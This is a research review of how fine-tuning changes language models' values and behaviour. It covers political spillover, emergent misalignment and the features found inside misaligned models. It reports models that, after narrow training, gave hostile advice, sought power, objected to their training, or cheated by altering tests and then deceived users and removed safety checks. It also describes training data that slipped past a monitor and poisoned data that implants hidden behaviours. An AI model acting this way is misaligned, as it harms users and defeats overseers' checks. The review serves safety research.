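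To test whether the effect needs text written by a language model, the researchers also trained two models on questions and answers published by American think tanks. The conservative and libertarian material moved the ten-category average 0.07 to the right, but the share of answers to the extreme prompts that scored 0.7 or more rose from 0.4% to 24.7%. The progressive material moved the average 0.11 to the left, and the share of very extreme answers rose to 5.1%. A developer who looked only at the averages would have thought the first model safer. These sets were more openly political than the others and covered different subjects, so they do not allow a fair comparison between left and right.

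Screening can also fail when someone tries to defeat it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had Claude write training data as a stress test, and some of it passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses but still made a small research model misbehave. A monitor that reads examples one at a time can judge the content of each, but nobody yet knows how to predict from the examples how training on all of them will change a model.

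### What stayed where it was

Answers to harmless questions about hobbies and games, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed, shifting by 0.02 for Econ-Right and 0.05 for Econ-Left. Scores on a standard test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original model's 94.6% for every model except one, which Graham and colleagues had trained on false claims about food. Econ-Right's answers challenged users' delusions slightly more strongly than the original model's did.

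Some unexpected answers also changed. The researchers asked 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model chose "right" over "left" 45% of the time, compared with 49% for Econ-Right and 36% for Econ-Left. Econ-Right also chose starboard (the right-hand side) over port more often than the original did. But every model chose east and west equally often. So the effect probably comes from an association between words, not from the model's views.

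Answers to the hobby questions did not stay the same in every experiment. For the food models, the judge scored how credulous an answer sounded, and the wellness model's answers about hobbies shifted by 0.27, more than any average political shift in the table. The model presumably used the wellness voice for hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles too. This is a change in behaviour, but it would be an exaggeration to call it a change in values.

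In Google's Gemma-3, a smaller open model with 12 billion weights, the effect was much weaker. Training on right-leaning economics moved the average 0.04 to the right, left-leaning economics moved it 0.09 to the left, and balanced economics moved it 0.06 to the right, further than the right-leaning version. When Gemma had to choose between two answers, the three versions fell in the expected order. It chose the left-coded answer 39% of the time before training, 21% after right-leaning economics, 32% after balanced and 46% after left-leaning. The direction of the change is similar in a second model, but its size depends heavily on the model and the test.

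Mixing in ordinary data weakened the change but did not fully contain it. Graham and colleagues added 200 everyday questions, about programming and similar tasks, to the 200 on economics. Econ-Right's shift fell from 0.20 to 0.02 and remained significant only on the environment and science. Econ-Left kept half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original model in all ten categories. The researchers think this is because GPT-4.1 already leans left, so dilution weakens a shift more when it goes against that lean.

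Mixing may also hide a change without removing it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a newsletter that summarises new research, describes experiments in which mixed-in data suppressed bad behaviour on a standard test, but the behaviour returned when prompts resembled the training examples. Adding clean data can even help implant a hidden behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which poisoned examples had little effect on their own but implanted such a behaviour once clean examples were added.

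### Emergent misalignment

In the most famous case of a change that spread, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on about 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful towards people. On a longer list of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was just under 6%. They called this spread to unrelated questions emergent misalignment.

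*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) notes that matched control models did not show the effect. In one of them, the code had the same flaws, but the user had requested it for a computer security class, and the model stayed well behaved. So the effect depended on the flawed code appearing in a setting where writing it was harmful.

Other researchers soon reproduced the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* replaced the code with new sets of harmful training data and found the effect in three model families, including in some very small models. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it with reinforcement learning.

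In a pre-registered survey, experts failed to predict this result before it was published. Soligo and colleagues describe the survey in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* and take the failure as a sign of how poorly we understand the way language models generalise from their training.

Experts' surprise at emergent misalignment is good evidence that they didn't know what causes it. People can sometimes understand a system well and still fail to predict it. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere but can't say whether it will rain three weeks from now, because tiny differences in today's weather grow too quickly. But if emergent misalignment depended on tiny accidents of training, it would not keep turning up in different models, at different sizes and with different data. Experts could have predicted such a regular effect if they had known its cause.

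The survey can't show what researchers know today, though. Soligo and colleagues later found that a model can learn only the narrow task if training includes a penalty that keeps the change from spreading. Without the penalty, the general change fits the data better and is more stable than the narrow one. This resembles the toy model with two weights, where gradient descent reached a solution that also changed the answers about crime.

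### How broad is "broad"?

Some critics think the name is an overstatement. One pointed out in an online discussion that the 20% comes from questions the researchers had selected. On the longer list, the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was 5.7%, hardly higher than the 5.2% for a copy that had merely been trained to comply with harmful requests. In a smaller open model, the rate was only 4% to 5% on either list. Later experiments got stronger results by training on bad advice instead of code, but the test questions also ask for advice, so they resemble that training more closely.

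The researchers who ran those later experiments replied that they count domains by subject. In their view, a model trained to recommend the wrong vitamin has moved a long way from medicine when it advises a user to start a pyramid scheme or murder her husband. The critic thought "bad advice" was one fairly small category. Neither side had a measure of distance between subjects that could settle the disagreement.

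*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, an online post by students at Georgia Tech, argues that the standard test counts other failures as emergent misalignment. The students fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary data sets, including one of short stories, and the test reported misalignment. When they read the answers, they found that many had been mislabelled. For example, the model trained on fiction answered a serious question about scuba diving with a rambling tale, which the judge marked as misaligned. The students distinguish between a model that gives bad financial advice when asked about money, one that brings up finance where it doesn't belong, and one that has become hostile in general. They count only the last as emergent misalignment. When they told the judge to do the same, the rates fell sharply, and the models trained on fiction and finance data showed only traces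 of it.

A researcher on the original experiment replied that he had anticipated part of the problem by giving his judge a separate label for answers that were just irrelevant code, which models trained on code sometimes produce for no reason. He thought the remaining errors didn't matter much for deciding whether the effect exists, since anyone can read the answers and find clearly hostile ones. But those errors matter a great deal for claims that one model is more misaligned than another.

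*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines this more strictly. Fine-tuning must have caused the increase in misaligned behaviour, both the prompts and the content of the answers must lie outside the subject of the training data, and the model must not simply have become less capable. The benchmark built on this definition includes control models trained on harmless data. It also shows that two models with the same rate of misalignment on the original eight questions can misbehave in quite different ways.

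These critics are right about the numbers, and 20% is a poor summary of the original experiment. But the definition of misalignment matters less to a developer than to a researcher. A short story doesn't help a user who asks whether it is safe to dive alone, whether or not the story counts as misaligned. All three kinds of answer are off-target effects if the developer wanted something else.

### Forecasting without looking inside

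Surprising results are only part of the evidence about understanding. Graham and colleagues also found a quick way to forecast some of their results before any training. They put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt, told it to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics, and asked it the test questions. This few-shot prompting takes only minutes, and they repeated it with five different draws of examples. The table compares the average shifts from prompting with the shifts after fine-tuning, for two pairs of models. The training examples for Music-Classical and Music-Popular were longer answers about taste, one set snobbish about classical music and the other open to everything.

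| Training data | Same subject: few-shot | Same subject: fine-tuned | Other subjects: few-shot | Other subjects: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Econ-Left | +0.17 | +0.24 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Econ-Right | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Music-Popular | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| Music-Classical | 0.00 | −0.18 | +0.11 | −0.03 |

The researchers conclude that few-shot prompting shows the direction of the change and that fine-tuning then moves the model further that way. This is right for Econ-Left and Music-Popular. A developer who had tried the prompt first would have known that fine-tuning would move her model left on health and criminal justice, and roughly how far.

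The forecast failed for the other two models. Five right-leaning answers about economics shifted the model on economics but left the average on other subjects almost unchanged. They moved it slightly to the left on criminal justice, where fine-tuning later moved it furthest to the right. The forecast from the classical music answers was a clear move to the left, which didn't happen. The examples didn't move the model noticeably to the right on other subjects in any of the four cases, so the two successes may be partly due to GPT-4.1's general tendency to give left-leaning answers to prompts like these.

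Graham and colleagues also tried the method on other people's data. When they put examples of insecure code into the prompt, the model's answers remained almost perfectly aligned, scoring 94 out of 100, compared with 88 after fine-tuning. A developer relying on this preview would have missed emergent misalignment, as the experts did. The researchers think that fine-tuning can override a model's safety training but a prompt can't. If so, the preview is least reliable when fine-tuning would override that training, which is what a developer would most want to know.

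Another data set trains a model to say that it is conscious. Researchers had already fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it and counted how often the model then expressed 20 attitudes that the data doesn't mention. The averages were close, at 31.5% after fine-tuning and 27.4% with the few-shot prompt, but the individual attitudes matched less well. The model said it wanted more power 87% of the time with the prompt and 51% after fine-tuning. It objected to training on false documents 20% of the time with the prompt and 55% after fine-tuning.

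Even a perfect forecast of this kind wouldn't show that anyone understood the model. A tailor can find out what colour a coat will be by dyeing a scrap of the cloth, without knowing any chemistry. The developer likewise relies on the model to pick up what its training examples have in common, then reads the result. She learns something useful about this model and these examples, but she couldn't say why the answers about taxes affect the answers about prisons, or what she would have to change in them to prevent it.

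So good predictions are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, unless they are based on an account of how the model works. Bad predictions are stronger evidence that understanding is lacking, at least where the effect is regular. Terry had a theory about how tastes and politics go together, which led him to expect his two models to move apart. When they moved in the same direction, he reported that the theory had failed. He might have predicted this result by putting five of his sports answers into a prompt, but that would not have given him a better theory.

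## What has been found inside models whose values were shifted?

Training a model on taxes can change its answers about prisons. To find out why, researchers compare its activations before and after training, or compare the activations of two copies trained in opposite directions, and then intervene on the differences. This takes more work than steering, and so far it has partly explained some quite specific changes.

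### Neurons that differ between left and right

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that carry a political shift from one subject to another. They used the slanted answers on six subjects from Chen and colleagues' experiment, and four open models with between three and eight billion weights. For each subject, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning ones. They then ran both copies on the same text and gave every MLP neuron a score,

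$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_{\text{right}}(t)-a_{\text{left}}(t)\big)^2},$$

where $a_{\text{right}}(t)$ and $a_{\text{left}}(t)$ are the neuron's activity in the two copies at token $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answers. A neuron with an activity of 0.9 in the right-leaning copy and 0.2 in the left-leaning one at every token scores 0.7. A neuron that responds identically in both scores zero.

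For each topic, the researchers listed the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. They called the neurons on all six lists, about 4.35% of all the neurons in a model, general political neurons. They called the rest of each list, about 0.65% of the model's neurons, topic-specific. That name is slightly misleading, because by their formula a neuron on five of the six lists still counts as topic-specific.

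They tested both groups with activation patching. They recorded the neurons' activity in a right-leaning copy and copied it into the original model while it wrote its own answers. GPT-4o-mini then classed each answer as left (−1) or right (+1), with no neutral option. Patching the general neurons moved answers to the right across the subjects, while patching the neurons specific to one subject mainly moved answers on that subject. The groups differ in size, with nearly seven times as many general neurons, but the result shows that these neurons' activity can affect the model's politics.

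If the general neurons cause the spillover, leaving them unchanged during training should reduce it. The researchers' method, InhibitFT, sets the gradient to zero for these neurons' output weights and trains the other neurons as usual. They measured spillover as the root-mean-square change in a model's score on the five subjects it was not trained on. As a control, they froze randomly chosen neurons instead. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on right-leaning answers.

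| Subject of training | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Zhang and colleagues report that InhibitFT reduces spillover by about 20% on average. For this model, that figure matches the 0.21-point fall on their scale, from 0.63 to 0.42. As a share of the original spillover, the reduction is a third in this model and between 35% and 40% in the other three. The method therefore works better than a 20% reduction, but most of the spillover remains. After training on science, the method removes hardly any of it.

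The remaining spillover has at least two possible explanations. Other parts of the model may also carry politics from one subject to another, in which case the general neurons are only part of the explanation. Or the general neurons may still be carrying it, because freezing a neuron's output weights doesn't freeze its activity, which can change when training alters the earlier layers that feed into it. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues made GPT-2 medium less abusive, the toxic neurons became less active although their own weights had barely changed. Researchers could separate the two explanations by restoring the general neurons' original activity in a fine-tuned model and measuring how much of the spillover disappears.

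When the researchers raised the threshold from 5% to 25%, InhibitFT froze many more neurons, including all the earlier ones, but the mean spillover for Llama-3.1-8B rose again to 0.58. They think the larger set no longer separates general neurons from topic-specific ones. That may be so, but if the spillover had come mainly through the original neurons, freezing them along with others should still have blocked it. Training apparently fit the examples in another way that also affected the other subjects.

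It is also unclear whether the general neurons have much to do with politics. The score doesn't allow for how much a neuron's activity normally varies, so a neuron whose activity varies a lot can score high after almost any training. The researchers could have checked this by fine-tuning one copy of a model on formal cake recipes and another on chatty ones, but they tried no such contrast. If many of the same neurons had scored highest, "political" would be the wrong name for them. Freezing random neurons is a weaker control, because most of them probably have little effect on the output anyway.

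Researchers have had a similar dispute about facts. Some found MLP neurons that seemed to store particular facts, and edited models on that basis. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) argues that MLPs instead hold complex "token expression patterns", which are regularities in word use that often make sense to a linguist but don't correspond to facts. Most of the political neurons are in the topmost layers, close to where the model outputs its next word, so they too may help produce one side's vocabulary without representing a political position.

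For now, we know where the general neurons are but not the mechanism, which would include what makes them respond and how their activity moves an answer about immigration to the right. Knowing the location is still useful. Chen and colleagues' behavioural tests had shown that training on race could affect answers about science, but nobody could have used those tests to work out which 4% of the neurons to freeze. Zhang and colleagues made a prediction about which neurons to freeze, and it was partly right.

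### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied the causes of emergent misalignment. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked this model for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. The model had learned something broader than bad car advice, so the researchers examined its activations to find out what.

They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million candidate features. They had trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that existed before OpenAI turned it into an assistant, because they suspected that the concepts behind such broad changes form early. Then they narrowed down the features in stages:

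1. They ran the original model and nine misaligned ones on 44 test prompts, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
2. They took the top 1,000 and steered the original model with each one.
3. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they looked for the greatest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.
4. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment at that strength, and checked that subtracting these features made the misaligned models behave better.

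The feature with the strongest effect was tenth in the original ranking. To find out what it represented, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most. In ordinary documents, these were mostly quotations from morally questionable people, such as wartime airmen joking about the country houses they had shot at. In conversations with chatbots, they were often jailbreaks. The researchers named the feature "toxic persona".

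It is easy to read a label like this into a few examples, so it matters whether the label predicts anything new. If the feature represents a character and not just nasty content, it should respond more to jailbreaks that ask the assistant to play somebody without scruples than to those that use another trick, such as claiming to do historical research. Given one jailbreak of each kind, the feature is more active on the one with a character about 93% of the time. Steering also supports the label. When a user offered the steered model a single wish, it answered like a comic-book villain and wished for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

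The researchers also partly explained why training on bad advice would strengthen this feature. They added its direction to the original model, changed nothing else, and measured the loss on each training set. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. So a training algorithm can reduce its error by making the model more like this character, and the model then picks up the character's other habits too. The change in loss, which a developer could calculate before training on the data, was also a good predictor of whether the data contained bad advice. On a measure where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 for individual examples and 0.91 for averages over 6,000.

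### What the feature can detect

In these experiments, the rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. A developer can also identify a badly misaligned model by asking it a few questions, so the more interesting result is that the feature sometimes rose when a model's answers still looked fine.

The researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. The models became misaligned once about 25% of the examples were incorrect for health advice, and about 75% for code. The feature was already substantially more active at 5% incorrect examples, when the misalignment score was still 0%. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks, such as by altering the tests that checked its work. The model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but the feature was more active than in a copy that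 had learned to do the tasks honestly. In further tests, the cheating model was also more likely to deceive users and to remove safety checks from software.

Looking inside the models succeeded in these cases where the standard behavioural test had found nothing. But the researchers already knew which feature to watch, because they had found it using prompts known to bring out the misbehaviour, so Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward case. When they ranked the features using only the training examples, the toxic persona came 58th. Three features for sarcasm were also in the top 100, but two of the ten important features fell outside the top 1,000. A developer could read through 100 features and perhaps notice the toxic persona, but this would be harder if she didn't know that anything was wrong.

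The researchers did not need the feature to cure the misalignment either. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%. Anyone could have found this cure by trial and error, but the persona account makes it less surprising, because good advice of any kind should be out of character for the villainous persona.

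The researchers acknowledge gaps in this account. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona makes it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas models trained on bad advice do both. A different feature, for sarcasm and satire, can produce the factual errors. No single feature reproduces any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour. Some models trained on answers written by people also gave harmful replies, mostly when they were becoming incoherent, but the toxic persona was not very active in these models. The researchers think circuit analysis may be needed to find out how these features interact with each other and with the rest of the model.

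OpenAI has continued this work. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, traced misaligned answers to features instead of starting by comparing two models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looks at features that suppress misalignment rather than cause it. These features are connected with being a helpful assistant.

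### Where a persona might come from

If the persona exists before fine-tuning, the model presumably learned it from its original training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tried to find out what kind of text that was. They took four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and trained one copy of each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another on good advice in the same field. Comparing the two copies let them ignore features that had changed only because of the training's subject, such as medicine.

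Their features worked much as OpenAI's had. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" version of itself. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Steering with randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But only about 20% of the features selected as plausible causes worked, and those whose activity had risen more were no more likely to work. Some of the features that were best at making a well-behaved model misbehave did little to improve a misaligned one. So a rise in a feature's activity, or success in steering with it in one direction, is not enough to show that the feature matters in the fine-tuned model.

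The researchers then ran the models on a million web pages and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that had caused misalignment. Stories and fan pages about villains ranked high, as did accounts of domination and abuse. Other features responded to a tone, such as mockery or irony, across many subjects. Many of the pages, such as a fan's description of a wicked sorcerer, were not harmful in themselves.

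This ranking can't show that the pages taught the models anything. The companies have not published the original training data, so Vetter and colleagues used a public collection of web text as a substitute. Even if a model did see a certain page, a feature can respond strongly to that page without having been learned from it. Testing the connection would require training models from scratch with and without such pages, which the researchers could not afford.

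The researchers tested whether fine-tuning on the pages could cause emergent misalignment. They took 1,000 of the highest-scoring pages for a feature, used a language model to write a matching question for each, and cleaned up the formatting but kept the human-written text. Gemma 3 trained on these gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and at that point 32% of its answers were incoherent. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on these raised the misalignment rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Training on new questions and answers based on random web pages gave a rate of 4.0%.

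The content of the pages matters, but villainous text also seems to have much more effect when it reads like something an assistant would say. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model has already learned to the role of the assistant, rather than teach it a new one. This would also help explain why a small amount of training can have such a large effect. They don't yet know whether assistant-like text has more effect mainly because of its question-and-answer format or because of something about the way language models write.

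### A character, or closeness to the training data?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that researchers have made too much of personas. They offer a simpler account, in which misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data from the original model's point of view. They ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its activations. For each of 822 test prompts, they then measured the distance

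$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \bar{h}_{\text{train}}\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's activation vector for the prompt and $\bar{h}_{\text{train}}$ the average for the training data. The distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

After training, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. In the original models it was close to zero, so the closer prompts didn't already draw more harmful answers. Nobody could have forecast this by reading the prompts, because a request for a poem doesn't obviously resemble insecure code more than a request for a translation does. The −0.73 somewhat overstates how well distance predicts harmfulness, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts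 and reported the layer with the highest correlation. A forecast for a single prompt would be less reliable.

They also tested what they take the persona account to imply, which is that a model fine-tuned into an evil character should behave like one simply told to be evil. With an instruction to be evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08 across four models, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the correlation was strongly positive in Gemma 3 and −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning. The comparison is good evidence that the two ways of making a model misbehave often differ, but it doesn't distinguish them in Olmo.

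A second experiment is harder for the simplest persona accounts to explain. Earlier work, including Soligo's, had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice share nearly the same misalignment direction (the difference between their average activations on misaligned and aligned answers). Li and colleagues found the same for medical and financial advice, but in Olmo the direction from insecure code was almost at right angles to the one from medical advice. When they removed the medical model's own direction from its activations, its misalignment rate fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, as a developer might if she assumed that all misaligned models share one direction, the rate rose to 15.3%.

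The form of the training data mattered here too. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average, although the content stayed the same. This fits the results for web pages.

Li and colleagues conclude that a general evil persona doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, so personas may still be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues had already found that different training sets strengthen different mixtures of features, so their account doesn't need a single evil persona that appears in every context. A prompt's distance from the training data could help predict where a model will misbehave, and the strengthened features could help predict what kind of misbehaviour to expect. Distance alone doesn't explain why a model trained on insecure code gives malicious answers to nearby prompts rather than merely careless ones.

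### Forcing a narrow lesson

Neither account fully explains why a model that learns to give bad medical advice also behaves badly in other areas. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues made a model that gave bad advice only about medicine and compared it with one whose bad behaviour had spread to other areas.

Training a model to give bad medical advice without making it misaligned on other subjects was surprisingly difficult. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model with 14 billion weights gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the misalignment still spread when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When they diluted the bad advice enough to stop the spread, the model gave bad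 medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the narrow task.

They succeeded by changing the loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}} + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss on the bad medical advice. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's on questions about other subjects, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. With a large enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the model can represent the narrow solution, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

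The researchers then compared the two solutions on three measures. To measure efficiency, they scaled each model's learned change up and down and recorded the loss on the medical examples at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change to the model. Gradient descent also led to the smaller change in the toy model with two weights, but there both solutions fitted the data equally well, whereas here the general solution fits even the medical examples better.

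For stability, they mixed noise into the learned weights:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y,$$

where $x$ is what the model learned, $y$ is random noise at right angles to it, and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level. Finally, they measured how much each solution changed the model's predictions on ordinary text of the kind it had first learned from. The general solution changed them more for its size, which suggests that it uses a distinction that already matters a great deal to the model.

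This work can reveal differences that behavioural tests miss. Some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers and looked as narrow as the others. But when the researchers scaled up what these models had learned, general misalignment appeared. The models had learned it too weakly for it to show in their answers. The models trained with a strong penalty passed this test, but they too became generally misaligned when the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical examples.

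It is still unclear why the general solution fits the medical examples better. One of the researchers has suggested that a narrow model needs something like a switch that detects medical questions, and that the loss rises sharply whenever the switch fails. Suppose a general model gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. A narrow model might give 95% of them a probability of 0.55, but only 0.001 to the other 5%, where its switch fails. Its average probability is higher, at 0.52, but its loss is also higher, at 0.91. One objection is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and a narrow model could give bad advice in uncertain cases too. Nobody has yet shown that such a switch exists or that it fails often enough to matter.

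The researchers acknowledge that their measures, efficiency and stability, lack a strong theoretical basis and have not been tested as predictions. They calculated these measures after training both models, so a developer can't use them to predict how a model trained on her own data will generalise. They suspect that the explanation lies in the model's original training, but did no experiments to test this.

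Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to prevent the general solution by a different method. Before any fine-tuning, he had a model of the same size read identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. He used the differences in its activations to find a small set of directions for this contrast. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, whereas the penalty had kept this narrow behaviour and blocked only the general one. These directions may therefore be involved in giving any kind of reckless advice.

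Nadaf also removed the same directions from the weight updates while leaving the activations alone, which barely changed the misalignment rate (26.6% compared with 26.7%). The two experiments are not perfectly comparable because they trained different parts of the model, and both used a single model. Still, they are a reason to be careful with InhibitFT, which also restricts changes to weights. If training can change the political neurons' activity without changing the weights that InhibitFT holds fixed, those neurons could be more important than the remaining spillover suggests.

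## Does a steering vector that works reveal what the model computes?

Researchers who think they have found the direction that represents politeness in a model often test it by adding it to the activations. If the answers become more polite, they know that the direction can affect politeness. The model may still not use this direction when it is polite without the added vector, because adding a vector can change the output by a route that the model does not normally use.

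Steering replaces the activation vector $h$ at some layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. In the usual contrastive recipe, $x_i^+$ asks for a polite answer, $x_i^-$ asks for a rude answer to the same question and, for $N$ such pairs,

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big].$$

This vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. If the polite prompts also tend to be longer, part of $v$ will represent length. The experimenter may never notice this if she only checks whether the answers are polite.

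### Different vectors, same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that nobody can recover a unique steering vector from its effect on the output. When $\alpha$ is small, the model's token scores $o$ change roughly in proportion to it:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v.$$

The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how fast each token's score changes as each number in $h$ increases. If some nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ changes the scores by the same amount as $v$. The same is true of $v + 2v_0$, $v + 3v_0$ and so on, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

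Suppose the activations are two numbers and the output is a score that depends only on the first, so $J = (1, 0)$. The vectors $v = (1, 0)$ and $v' = (1, 5)$ both raise the score by $\alpha$. Their cosine similarity is $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.20, so they point in very different directions, but anyone who sees only the score cannot tell which one the experimenter added. A researcher who examined $v'$ to find out how the model works would mostly be looking at the second number, which has no effect on the output.

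The argument is sound, but it fits real models only approximately. $J$ is different for every prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have some effect on another. It may also be that no vector has exactly zero effect, since a model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in $h$, and every direction could affect at least one token's score. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that this is theoretically possible but think most directions have very little effect in practice. If they are right, many quite different vectors will have nearly the same effect, at least at low strengths.

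### Testing whether vectors are equivalent

To test their argument, Venkatesh and Kurapath made steering vectors for five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 50 pairs of prompts per trait. They added a random vector at right angles to each steering vector, and used other models to score how strongly the answers to 100 new prompts showed the trait. They measured the difference this made with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a *d* below 0.2 is negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average *d* was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

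But every random vector had a length of 1, while the steering vectors kept the lengths the recipe gave them. If a steering vector has a length of 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than six degrees, which probably wouldn't change the answers much.

The researchers also ran a fairer version with random vectors as long as the steering vectors. Adding one of these changed the token scores 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector did for Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much for Llama. A vector perpendicular to $v$ can still affect the output, because $J$ need not send it to zero. If $J$ were $(1, 1)$ in the two-number example, the perpendicular vector $(0, 1)$ would raise the score as much as $(1, 0)$ does.

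Venkatesh and Kurapath take the same measurements as support for their view, because replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores even more than adding a random one did. But replacing the steering vector also removes its effect, so the two changes aren't directly comparable. If the two vectors have equally large and unrelated effects, adding the random vector should change the scores $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, times as much as replacing the steering vector with it. For four of Qwen's five traits, the ratio was between 0.71 and 0.73.

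They also compared two ways to make a vector: the usual method, and taking the direction along which the activations for the same prompts varied most (the first principal component). For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, but their scores differed by a *d* of only 0.19.

The comparison did not include unsteered answers, so the similar scores could also mean that neither kind of vector had any effect. There is some reason to suspect this. Principal component analysis finds a line, and the choice of which end to call positive is arbitrary. If a vector pointing one way along the line makes answers more cheerful, the opposite vector should make them gloomier. Yet all ten principal components, one for each combination of trait and model, gave about the same scores as the ordinary steering vectors. If all ten had strong effects,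 each must have pointed the right way by luck, and the chance of that is about one in a thousand.

A small *d* also does not prove that two vectors are equivalent. Showing equivalence requires testing whether the whole range of plausible differences lies within a limit set beforehand, which the researchers did not do. In a further experiment, *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to more variable classifier scores for these traits, but Cohen's *d* divides by the spread of the scores, so more variation should make it smaller. The classifiers also scored only the intended trait, so they would not detect a difference if two vectors made answers equally formal but one also made them less accurate.

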